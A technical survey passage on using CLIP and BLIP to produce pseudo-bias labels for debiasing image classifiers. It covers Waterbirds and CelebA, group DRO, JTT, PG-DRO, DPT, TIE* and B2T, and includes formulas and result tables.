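# Pseudo-bias labels from pretrained vision-language models: debiasing image classifiers without human annotation, and the pretraining data it depends on

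## Shortcuts, groups and the cost of labelling them

A pseudo-bias label is a tag that a model, rather than a person, attaches to a training image to record a property that could mislead an image classifier. An image classifier is a neural network that learns to sort pictures into classes from pictures that people have already sorted, without being told which part of each picture matters. If nearly all the waterbirds in its training set are on water, the water predicts the class almost as well as the bird does. A network that relies on the water will do well on similar pictures but is likely to misclassify a duck in a wood. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, or a spurious correlation. Shortcuts can do more harm in medicine. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks for recognising pneumonia that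 relied on metal tokens that appear in chest X-rays and differ between hospitals.

The best-known remedies work only if somebody has recorded the misleading property for every training image, such as whether it shows water or land, or which hospital it came from. Recording this is expensive, so since about 2022 researchers have tried to get the information from pretrained models that connect images with text, mainly CLIP and BLIP.

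### How a network learns the water

The standard demonstration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assembled from two older ones. They cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a new background, either water (an ocean or a natural lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set 95% of the waterbirds went onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water, and only 56 waterbirds on land. (The four sizes come from Kirichenko and colleagues, who list them against the wrong groups; the 95/5 split and the original count of 56 show which belongs where.)

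The background here is the *bias attribute*, a property of the image that correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it. All images that share a class and a bias attribute value form a *group*, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are *minority groups*, which are rare because they break the correlation.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on these images in the ordinary way. It got 97.3% of test images right on average, and 60.0% in the group where it did worst. That lower number is the *worst-group accuracy*, the usual measure of debiasing:

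$$\mathrm{WGA}(\theta)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \Pr\left[f_\theta(x)=y\mid g\right]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the class that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to image $x$, $y$ is the true class, and $\mathcal G$ is the set of groups. Average accuracy can stay high even when a small group does badly, because the average weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training data, so a classifier could get them all wrong and still score nearly 99%. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy by group for a similar run: 99.3% for landbirds on land and 96.3% for waterbirds on water, but 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land.

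In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) argue that a network uses a correlated attribute as a shortcut only if that attribute is easier to learn than the intended feature. They coloured handwritten digits so that each digit nearly always had its own colour. A network trained on these images to name the digit got 50.3% right on test images without the correlation, against 96.4% for a network trained on uncorrelated images. When the task was to name the colour, with the digit as the possible shortcut, the correlation barely reduced accuracy (99.97% against 100%). A network also learns the easier attribute first. The loss on images that fit the shortcut dropped quickly to near zero, while the loss on the others rose at the start and fell only later.

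However, the network still learns features of the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the usual Waterbirds images and found a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. For a network trained without any minority images, the same change raised it from 38.4% to 94%. Much of the problem is therefore that the last layer gives too much weight to the background relative to the bird's features.

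### CelebA and MetaShift

Waterbirds is artificial, so its bias could be dismissed as a product of how the dataset was built. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, partly answers that objection. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the bias attribute is gender. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or less than 1%. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in the worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

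MetaShift also consists of natural photographs. Liang and Zou (2022) built it from Visual Genome, an image collection with tags for the objects and settings in each picture. For each class, they grouped the images that share a tag, such as cats with a sink, and kept the sets above a minimum size, which left 12,868 sets across 410 classes. Researchers can mix these sets in different proportions for training and testing to create a correlation of any strength they want. Debiasing studies mostly use the cat-versus-dog task, in which the training set shows cats mainly indoors and dogs mainly outdoors.

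### Ordinary training, group DRO and DFR

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the weights that make the average loss over the training set as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\theta;(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of training images, $x_i$ is the $i$-th image and $y_i$ is its class. The loss $\ell$ grows as the network's output gets further from the right class, and "arg min" means the value of $\theta$ that makes the expression after it smallest. Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land have almost no effect on the $\theta$ chosen.

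Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, is Sagawa and colleagues' remedy. It takes the average loss within each group and minimises the largest of these averages:

$$L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in S_g}\ell\big(\theta;(x_i,y_i)\big),\qquad \hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal G}\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here $S_g$ is the set of training images in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of images in that set, and $L_g$ is their average loss. If waterbirds on land have the highest loss at some point in training, the objective at that point is their loss alone, however few they are. The loss on any mixture of the groups can be no higher than the loss on the worst group, so a network with a low worst-group loss also has a low loss on a test set with the groups in other proportions. At test time the network takes only the image as input, but the training objective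 can't be computed without the group labels, which determine the images in each $S_g$.

Group DRO also needs strong regularization, because large networks can fit every training image, and then every group's loss falls to zero and there is no worst-group loss left to reduce. With standard settings, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA, where both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds, while ERM with the same penalty got 37.8% and 21.3%.

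Kirichenko and colleagues based deep feature reweighting (DFR) on their grey-background experiment. DFR takes a network trained with ERM and replaces only its last layer, fitting the new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

### What people have to annotate

Group DRO requires a person to label the bias attribute for every image in the training set and the validation set, the held-out images researchers use to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty. For CelebA, that means labelling 182,637 images, according to Ghosal and Li (2023) in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*. DFR needs the attribute only for a small balanced set, which its inventors took from the validation images. DFR reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

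The benchmarks make this look cheaper than it is. The makers of Waterbirds knew every background because they had pasted it in. CelebA came with 40 attributes per face, gender among them, and MetaShift inherits its tags from Visual Genome. Somebody with a new dataset has none of this. As Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, point out, the annotator needs a clear understanding of the bias attribute as well as of the class, and that is after somebody has worked out which attribute to look for. (What such work costs per image is a matter for "The image-text data behind the labels, and what hand labels cost instead".)

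Several methods described by their authors as free of group annotation still need bias labels for their validation images, because they choose their settings by worst-group accuracy. When Liu and colleagues tuned their method, JTT, for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. With labels for only 119 Waterbirds validation images, a tenth of the usual set, JTT still reached 86.9%, but with half that number it dropped to 76.0%. The Waterbirds validation set also makes tuning easier because it has as many waterbirds on land as on water. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a validation set as skewed as the training data would make tuning harder and noisier.

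An early result suggested that imperfect labels can provide most of the benefit of true ones, at least when the labelled attribute is closely related to the bias attribute. In a side experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues withheld gender and gave group DRO the attribute "wearing lipstick" instead, along with four irrelevant ones such as "eyeglasses". Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using gender and 37.8% for ERM.

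### Doing without most of the labels

Before researchers turned to vision-language models, they tried to find the minority groups using the classifier's mistakes, its internal features, or a few human labels.

Since a network learns the shortcut first, the images it gets wrong early on are likely to be those that break it. Learning from Failure (LfF), the method of Nam and colleagues in 2020, trains two networks side by side. The loss for the biased one exaggerates whatever it already finds easy: if it gives the right class a probability $p$, its ordinary gradient is multiplied by $p^q$, with $q$ a setting between 0 and 1. Training of the other network then gives each image the weight

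$$W(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_B(x)}{\mathrm{CE}_B(x)+\mathrm{CE}_D(x)}$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_B$ and $\mathrm{CE}_D$ are the usual classification losses (cross-entropy) of the biased and the debiased network. An image that the biased network finds hard gets a weight close to 1.

Just Train Twice (JTT) is simpler. Liu and colleagues train an ordinary network for a limited number of rounds, collect the training images it misclassifies, and train a second network on data with those images repeated many times. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Only 19.1% of the images in the set belonged to that group (the set's purity), but this was about sixteen times the group's share of the training data. The choice of individual images hardly matters, since accuracy only fell from 86.7% to 86.0% when Liu and colleagues swapped each one for a random image from the same group.

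Another method, GEORGE, comes from *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020). It trains a network with ERM, clusters the activations from just before the last layer separately within each class, and uses the clusters as the groups in group DRO. GEORGE uses no bias labels, even for validation. On Waterbirds it scored 76.2%, compared with 83.8% when the true bias labels were used only to choose which stage of training to keep.

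*Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2021) introduces BPA (bias pseudo-attribute), which also clusters features. It sorts each class into eight clusters and weights each cluster by its average loss divided by its size. Dividing by size matters more than the loss, since worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 57.4% with weighting by loss alone, 76.6% by size alone and 82.5% by both. Over 22 face attributes with gender as the bias, worst-group accuracy averaged 69.8% for BPA and 69.7% for group DRO with true labels, so clustering can be good enough where the network's features happen to separate the groups.

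In Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), Nam and colleagues (2022) train a second classifier to predict the bias attribute, using the validation labels that other methods use for tuning. Its predictions then label the whole training set for group DRO. Such a predictor soon becomes confident about the majority groups and then trains on its own guesses, so SSA sets a separate confidence threshold for each group to use about equally many images from each. With 5% of the CelebA validation labels, this raised the predictor's accuracy on blond men from 67.8% to 75.7%. Ghosal and Li propose a variant that keeps the predictor's probabilities instead of forcing a choice, since some Waterbirds backgrounds show both land and water. They report 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA.

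The table gives worst-group accuracies, in per cent, reported in papers from 2020 to 2022. Liu and colleagues ran ERM, LfF, JTT and group DRO themselves, and the inventors of the other methods reported their own scores.

| Method | Bias labels from people | Waterbirds | CelebA | ERM baseline (Waterbirds / CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | Validation set | 78.0 | 77.2 | 72.6 / 47.2 |
| JTT | Validation set | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 / 47.2 |
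| GEORGE | None | 76.2 | 53.7 | 63.3 / 40.3 |
| BPA | None for training | 71.4 | 82.5 | 62.4 / 41.0 |
| SSA | Validation set, also for training | 89.0 | 89.8 | 72.6 / 47.2 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4 | 88.9 | 72.6 / 47.2 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The ERM baselines differ by up to ten points on Waterbirds, partly because Liu and colleagues tuned even ERM by worst-group accuracy. BPA uses a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and group DRO gets only 80.8% on Waterbirds with that network. LfF seems particularly fragile. Seo and colleagues measured 34.2% for it on CelebA, below their own ERM baseline, and attributed this to LfF training only the classification layer at the end. SSA's position does hold up. In the SSA paper's own runs, group DRO with every label scored 89.2% and 88.5%, so a modest number of human labels, extended to the rest of the data by a model,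 did about as well as the full set.

GEORGE scored poorly on CelebA, where the cluster that best matched the blond men had a purity of about 14%. Sohoni and colleagues then clustered the features of BiT, an image model that others had pretrained on a very large collection, and left the rest of the method unchanged. Purity rose to 93% and worst-group accuracy from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% they got with true labels. On their other datasets, BiT's features did worse than the classifier's own. Outside knowledge can therefore help a great deal, but it doesn't always, and BiT gave them no way to specify which property the clusters should follow.

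### CLIP and BLIP

Text provides that way. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers (a vector). The training material is images from the web with their captions. You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, summarise the training as follows. Take a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions, let $v_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $u_j$ that of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1, and compute

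$$P(j\mid i)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, v_i^{\top}u_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\beta\, v_i^{\top}u_k)}$$

The product $v_i^{\top}u_j$ is large if the two vectors point the same way, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the probability concentrates on the best match. The result is the probability that caption $j$ belongs to image $i$. Training adjusts both networks to raise this probability for the true pairs, which lowers it for the other $N-1$ captions in the batch. It also does the same from captions to images.

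Once trained, a vision-language model can score how well any phrase fits an image, without a predefined list of classes. To label a photograph's background, a user compares the photograph with a phrase about land and a phrase about water and keeps the better match. This is called zero-shot labelling because it requires only a description of the attribute, with no labelled examples.

CLIP has shortcuts of its own. When You and colleagues plotted its image vectors for Waterbirds in two dimensions, the points separated by background much more clearly than by type of bird. That is a defect in a bird classifier and looks like an advantage in a model whose job is to label backgrounds, although a plot of this sort is no measure of accuracy. ("How accurate the labels are" has the measurements.)

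Researchers at Salesforce published BLIP in 2022. Unlike CLIP, it can generate text. It is trained to match images with text, much as CLIP is, and on two further tasks. The first is to classify whether an image and a text belong together, using a text network that also takes the image as input. The second is to generate a caption word by word from the image. With some extra training on questions and answers, BLIP can also answer questions about a picture, such as whether the bird is standing on land. A BLIP caption may mention things the user didn't specify, such as a forest, whereas CLIP needs the user to supply the phrases.

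## Labelling images for a bias that has been named

Once someone knows that the background misleads a bird classifier and is always either land or water, each training image still has to be labelled with one of the two. CLIP can do this from two short phrases. Ghosal and Li reported that it took 0.2 hours for Waterbirds and 0.6 hours for CelebA, while SSA's attribute predictor, which learns from human labels, took 7.3 and 5.2 hours. They wrote in 2023 that nobody before them had explored using CLIP to label groups. Their default method still trained a predictor on a small human-labelled set, and they described the CLIP version in an appendix. Several later methods start from CLIP's labels.

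### One phrase for each value

The user writes one phrase, or prompt, for each value of the bias attribute. For Waterbirds these could be "a photo with a land background" and "a photo with a water background". CLIP's text network turns each prompt into a vector, which only has to happen once, and its image network does the same for every training image. The user then compares each image with each prompt by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

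$$s_a(x)=\frac{\phi_I(x)^{\top}\phi_T(t_a)}{\|\phi_I(x)\|\,\|\phi_T(t_a)\|},\qquad \hat P(a\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s_a(x)/T\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(s_{a'}(x)/T\big)}$$

Here $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the image and text networks, $t_a$ is the prompt for value $a$, and $T$ is a temperature that the user sets. The formula is the same as the one for training CLIP, except that prompts replace captions and $1/T$ replaces $\beta$. The user can keep the probabilities (a soft label) or only the most probable value (a hard label). The dataset already records whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, so combining that label with the background label gives the group.

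As an example, take a photograph of a gull at the edge of a lake, and suppose that its similarity is 0.26 to the water prompt and 0.23 to the land prompt. Both figures are invented. The probabilities depend heavily on the temperature:

| Temperature $T$ | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| 1/30 | 71.1% | 28.9% |
| 0.01 | 95.3% | 4.7% |

The hard label is "water" in every row because dividing both similarities by the same temperature can't change which is larger. The temperature therefore affects only methods that use the probabilities.

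The direction of this setting is easy to get wrong. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that divides the similarities by a temperature of 30. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with two options, dividing by 30 would keep every probability at or below 51.7%. The number makes sense as a multiplier, which corresponds to the third row of the table.

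Each value of the bias attribute needs at least one prompt. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, wrote three for each gender in CelebA. The male prompts were "A photo of a male", "A photo of a male celebrity" and "A photo of a man". The paper used these prompts to correct CLIP's text vectors, not to label images, but a user can label images by averaging the vectors of each value's prompts and comparing images with the averages.

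### Asking BLIP a question

BLIP can also label images by answering questions about them. The user gives it each image with a question such as "Is the bird on land or on water?" and records the answer. In *Language-Informed Visual Concept Learning*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) labelled images this way with BLIP-2, a later model in the same family. For every image they asked one question per property, for instance "what is the color of the object in the image". They wanted to teach an image generator to treat properties such as colour and material separately and did not test debiasing, but debiasing can use the same labelling step.

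An open question doesn't require the user to list the possible values in advance, but the answers come as free text. If BLIP outputs "beach" for one image and "reeds" for another, somebody has to decide whether each counts as land or water before the images can be grouped. The text alone also gives no probability, so it can serve only as a hard label. Lee and colleagues gave the answers a small weight in training, because relying on them more heavily would have reduced their model's output to a few fixed words. They found that BLIP-2 performed poorly on fine distinctions such as the style of an artwork. This is probably less of a problem for land and water than for a bias that people find hard to put into words.

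BLIP can also score how well a caption fits an image, much as CLIP does. Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan (2023), in *GELDA*, a tool for finding imbalances in datasets, use these scores to compare one caption for each value, plus a general one such as "a photo of a bird". They keep the best value only if its caption scores higher than the general one. An image that shows none of the listed values can therefore stay unlabelled, whereas the softmax over land and water has to divide 100% between the two, even for a bird against a plain sky. They considered the tool a help to human annotators but not accurate enough to replace them.

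### Training on probabilities: PG-DRO

With a hard label for every image, group DRO can run as if people had supplied the groups. Ghosal and Li's method, probabilistic group DRO or PG-DRO, keeps the probabilities instead, so that an image like the gull at the edge of the lake can count towards several groups at once. For image $x_i$ with class $y_i$, its share in group $g$ is

$$q_{ig}=\begin{cases}\hat P(a\mid x_i) & \text{if } g=(y_i,a)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

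At a temperature of 1/30 the gull would count 0.711 towards waterbirds on water and 0.289 towards waterbirds on land. It counts nothing towards either group of landbirds, because its class is not in doubt. PG-DRO then minimises the largest weighted average loss:

$$\tilde n_g=\sum_i q_{ig},\qquad \tilde L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i q_{ig}\,\ell\big(\theta;(x_i,y_i)\big),\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal G}\left[\tilde L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right]$$

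The effective size of a group, $\tilde n_g$, is the sum of all shares in it. The last term, which comes from Sagawa and colleagues' work on group DRO, is larger for small groups, so training puts more emphasis on them. Small groups need this because a network can memorise them without learning anything that carries over to new images. The user sets the term's strength, $C$. On Waterbirds, using $C = 2$ instead of 0 raised worst-group accuracy by 5.1 points, but a very high value can leave the large groups poorly fitted.

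If CLIP's predictions were all certain, each image would have $q_{ig}=1$ for one group and 0 for the others. The effective size $\tilde n_g$ would then equal the count $n_g$, the sum would run only over the images in $S_g$, and the expression in square brackets would become $L_g(\theta)+C/\sqrt{n_g}$. With $C=0$ this is the group DRO objective given earlier. PG-DRO therefore generalises group DRO, and any difference between the two comes from images with uncertain predictions.

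Ghosal and Li illustrated the benefit of using probabilities instead of hard labels on artificial data. They generated 4,000 points, 95% of which followed the shortcut, and trained an attribute predictor on 100 labelled points. Its probabilities were uncertain for some of the minority points, and it misclassified some of them. Hard labels gave these errors full weight, and the resulting classifier relied more on the shortcut than one trained on the probabilities. On real images the gain was smaller. With CLIP as the labeller, PG-DRO's worst-group accuracy was 1.8 points above that of group DRO on Waterbirds and 1.0 above on CelebA. The standard deviation of PG-DRO's results across runs was 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA.

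Soft labels also make the choice of temperature more important, because minority groups are so small. If each of the 1,057 waterbirds on water got a 4.7% probability of land, as the gull does at the lowest temperature in the table, together they would add about 50 to the effective size of the waterbirds-on-land group, which has only 56 real members. Nearly half of the group's effective size would then come from waterbirds on water. At a temperature of 0.1 they would add about 450, far more than the real members contribute. This is a pessimistic case, since most images of open water should give a wider gap between the two similarities than the gull does, but it shows that probabilities close to 50% can distort a small group.

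### Learning the prompts: DPT

PG-DRO uses CLIP only to make the labels, and then trains a separate image network. In Debiased Prompt Tuning (DPT), Jiang and colleagues make CLIP itself the classifier. CLIP can already sort birds by comparing each image with "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", but it makes many mistakes in the minority groups. DPT leaves both of CLIP's networks as they are and changes only the text they receive. It replaces the words in front of the class name with vectors that no longer have to correspond to any words:

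$$t_k=[v_1,v_2,\dots,v_M,c_k]$$

Here $c_k$ is the vector for the name of class $k$. The vectors $v_1$ to $v_M$ start at random, and training adjusts only these. This way of learning prompts, called CoOp, is older than DPT. For Waterbirds, Jiang and colleagues used six vectors and give their size as 512 numbers each, which makes 3,072 trained numbers, compared with about 25.6 million in a ResNet-50. Because the image vectors never change, Jiang and colleagues computed them once and stored them, and training on Waterbirds then took less than five minutes.

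Ordinary prompt learning picks up the shortcut just as ERM does, so DPT adds group weights. It gets hard labels from CLIP with prompts such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water", combines them with the classes, and sets the weight of each image in group $g$ according to

$$\hat w_g\ \propto\ \frac{1}{N_g}\exp\left[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\right]$$

where $N_g$ is the number of images in the group and $\bar p_g$ is the average probability that the classifier currently gives to their correct class. The quantity $1-\bar p_g$ is thus the average probability of getting an image in that group wrong. The setting $\eta$ controls how much this matters. A final division makes the weights add up to the same total for each class, so that the more common kind of bird doesn't dominate.

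This example uses the true sizes of the two waterbird groups and again invents the average probability of the correct class, 0.9 on water and 0.6 on land. With $\eta=0$, the weights depend only on group size: each group gets half of the total weight, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 19 on water. With $\eta=5$, the land group gets 82% of the weight, and one waterbird on land counts as much as 85 on water. Jiang and colleagues found that $\eta$ values from 5 to 10 worked well and that extremely large ones could do harm. Unlike group DRO, this weighting keeps every group in the training loss.

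DPT re-estimates the weights for each batch of images, but moves only 30% of the way from the old weights to the new ones. Some smoothing is needed because a batch of 64 Waterbirds images contains, on average, fewer than one waterbird on land, so estimates from single batches would fluctuate. CLIP also labels the validation images, so DPT needs no human bias labels to choose its settings either. When Jiang and colleagues replaced CLIP's labels with the true ones and changed nothing else, worst-group accuracy moved by less than two points on each of their three datasets.

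### Correcting CLIP's own predictions

CLIP's labels are also useful to people who have no labelled training set and want CLIP itself to classify images without being misled by the background. Two methods do this by changing CLIP's vectors. One learns a new representation from a set of images, and the other subtracts a fixed amount from the vectors.

Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, take the first approach. They use CLIP's similarities twice, once with class prompts to guess the class of each image and once with attribute prompts to guess the bias attribute. From these guesses they learn two functions, one that turns CLIP's image vectors into new vectors $Z_I$ and one that turns its text vectors into $Z_T$. The functions maximise

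$$\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Y)+\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,Y)-\tau_I\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,A)-\tau_T\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,A)+\tau_z\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Z_T)$$

where $Y$ is the class and $A$ the bias attribute. $\mathrm{Dep}$ measures the statistical dependence between two quantities, including dependence that doesn't follow a straight line, and is zero if they are independent. The first two terms keep information about the class, the terms with a minus sign remove information about the attribute, and the last keeps images and texts comparable with each other. The settings $\tau_I$, $\tau_T$ and $\tau_z$ control the balance.

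With either function held fixed, the best choice of the other has an exact solution, so FairerCLIP alternates between them. Training is fast, taking 32 seconds on Waterbirds and 222 seconds on CelebA. After each round, FairerCLIP guesses the classes again from the improved vectors. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy to 86.1%, compared with 81.1% when the original guesses were kept. It never updates the attribute labels, because each round removes more information about the attribute and later guesses would be worse than those from CLIP's original vectors.

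TIE*, by Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, trains nothing. It gives each image the hard label $\hat a$ whose prompt fits best. It then takes the vector of that prompt, scaled to length 1, as the direction in which the background appears in CLIP's space, and shifts the image vector $h$ away from it:

$$h\ \leftarrow\ h-\lambda_{\hat a}v_{\hat a},\qquad \lambda_a=\mathbb E\left[h^{\top}v_a\right]$$

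Here $v_a$ is the direction for value $a$, and $\lambda_a$ is the average extent to which images with that label point along it. CLIP then classifies the shifted vector with the usual class prompts. All images labelled "water" move by the same amount, which preserves the differences among them. Lu and colleagues prefer this to an earlier method, ROBOSHOT, which removes each image's entire component along the unwanted direction and so distorts the distribution of the vectors. They prove that their shift is the best possible under a simplified model, in which the class and the background affect separate coordinates, which vary around their averages in a bell curve. CLIP's real vectors may not fit this model.

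TIE* applies the wrong shift when an image's label is wrong. If CLIP labels a waterbird on land as "water", TIE* subtracts a water component that the image has little of and leaves the land component in place. Lu and colleagues list wrong labels as a cause of failure. As a remedy, they trained a small network, a ResNet-18, on human-labelled examples to label the backgrounds. With 1,000 such examples, TIE* did almost as well on Waterbirds as it did with the true labels.

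Lu and colleagues also found that the wording of a prompt can matter a lot. With one version of CLIP on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 56.1% when the attribute prompts were the bare names of the backgrounds, 61.2% with "a photo with a water background" and its land counterpart, and 67.6% with a longer phrase that called the background "a spurious feature". In TIE*, the prompts supply both the labels and the direction of the shift. When they used the true labels and varied only the direction, the three results lay between 69.6% and 71.4%, so most of the difference must come from the labels. They recommend naming the attribute itself or specific examples of it, such as "lake" and "river", and advise against more general words like "fluid". Averaging five synonyms for each background helped by about four points with two of the three versions of CLIP they tried and made no real difference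 with the third.

TIE* is not quite zero-shot, because $\lambda_a$ is an average over many images and can't be computed from a single test photograph. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, object that the size of the shift has to be calibrated on training data for each dataset. Their method, DAT*, also needs a set of reference images. It sorts these into groups using the same attribute prompts, then lowers a test image's similarity to a group's prompt if the image lies far from that group's typical members. This can catch a photograph of a landbird on water that matches the prompt for a waterbird on water but doesn't resemble the images in that group. A wrong label from CLIP puts a reference image in the wrong group in DAT*, whereas in TIE* it moves the test image in the wrong direction.

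### What the person still supplies

All the methods that label with CLIP need a person to name the bias attribute and list its values. There can be more than two values. For a collection of satellite images, Lu and colleagues used five parts of the world, with prompts such as "over Europe". Ghosal and Li point out that such a list is much easier to get than a label for every image, but it assumes that somebody has already identified the bias. In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise TIE* for relying on this prior knowledge and propose a method that needs no attribute name.

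The attribute must also be one that a phrase can describe and the model can recognise. Jiang and colleagues give adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that mislead a classifier, as an example that does not meet this condition. They expect their method to be most useful for social biases such as age, gender and skin colour, whose names are known in advance, and in fields where an expert can say what to look for.

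Some of the methods need more than a list of values. PG-DRO and DPT require the true class of every training image, as any ordinary classifier does. FairerCLIP can predict the classes, but Dehdashtian and colleagues used human bias labels for the validation images to choose its settings on Waterbirds and CelebA. None of these methods helps a hospital whose staff haven't noticed that the metal tokens in their chest X-rays differ from those used elsewhere, since they have no reason to write a prompt about them.

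## Finding and naming a bias that nobody has specified

The staff of such a hospital face two separate tasks. A person or a program has to name the bias attribute, only once for a dataset or a class, and every image then needs a value of that attribute. A method can do well at one task and badly at the other. Naming the attribute "background" doesn't identify which photographs show water. JTT's error set contained most of the waterbirds on land, but the user has to look through the images to find out what they have in common.

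Since 2022, researchers have used text both to find biases and to name them. Most methods compare the images a classifier gets right with those it gets wrong, and look for words that fit one set better than the other. A few start from the training images, or even from a description of the task, without using the classifier's mistakes.

### Domino: find the group, then describe it

*Domino* (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) introduced the first method that both finds slices and describes them in words. A slice is a set of images that have something in common and on which the classifier does badly, so a minority group can be one. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, Domino first turns the validation images into vectors with CLIP or another model that handles both images and text. It then fits a mixture model, which sorts the vectors into overlapping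 clusters. The clustering also uses each image's true class and the classifier's prediction, so images tend to end up together if they look alike and the classifier makes the same mistake on them. Finally, Domino compares each slice with a stock of phrases and outputs the closest one.

Domino therefore labels the images before it has a name for the slice, and a muddled cluster is likely to get an unclear name. When Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 slices, it identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the exact name in 35% of settings.

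### B2T: keywords from the captions of wrong images

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, object that a fixed set of phrases limits a method to biases somebody has already thought of. Their method, Bias-to-Text (B2T), takes its words from captions and works in the opposite order, naming the bias before assigning the labels.

B2T collects the validation images of one class that the classifier gets wrong, and a captioning model called ClipCap describes each of them. A keyword extractor, YAKE, then picks out the words and short phrases that recur in these captions. For waterbirds they include "forest" and "bamboo", but also "bird" and "species", which could appear in a caption of any bird photograph. To separate the two kinds, B2T uses CLIP to measure whether a keyword $a$ fits the wrong images better than the correct ones:

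$$s(a)=\mathrm{sim}(a,D_{\mathrm{wrong}})-\mathrm{sim}(a,D_{\mathrm{correct}}),\qquad \mathrm{sim}(a,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\phi_I(x)^{\top}\phi_T(a)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{wrong}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{correct}}$ are the wrong and correct validation images of that class, and $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are again CLIP's two networks, here with vectors scaled to length 1. A word that fits both sets equally well gets a score near zero. The table gives the scores of five keywords for the waterbird class, in order of a second measure, the AUROC:

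| Keyword | AUROC | Score |
|---|---|---|
| forest | 0.25 | 2.27 |
| woods | 0.26 | 2.24 |
| bamboo | 0.29 | 2.85 |
| bird | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| species | 0.54 | −0.09 |

(Two cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2, so the published scores must include a multiplier, probably 100.)

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correctly classified image lies closer to the keyword than a randomly chosen misclassified one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the keyword is unrelated to the mistakes. Across B2T's keywords for waterbirds, the score and the AUROC had a correlation of −0.95, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that the score reflects how severe a bias is. But both numbers compare CLIP's similarities for misclassified and correctly classified images, so a strong correlation was almost guaranteed. A better test is whether the keywords help with another task. When Kim and colleagues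 added words with positive scores to CLIP's own class prompts for Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy rose from 50.3% to 61.7%, while words with negative scores lowered it to 45.4%. Adding the plain group names, such as "water background", raised it only to 53.7%.

The keywords describe the images that break the correlation. For example, the classifier associates blond hair with women, and B2T finds the keyword "man" for blond hair. This is convenient for debiasing because the keyword names the minority group directly.

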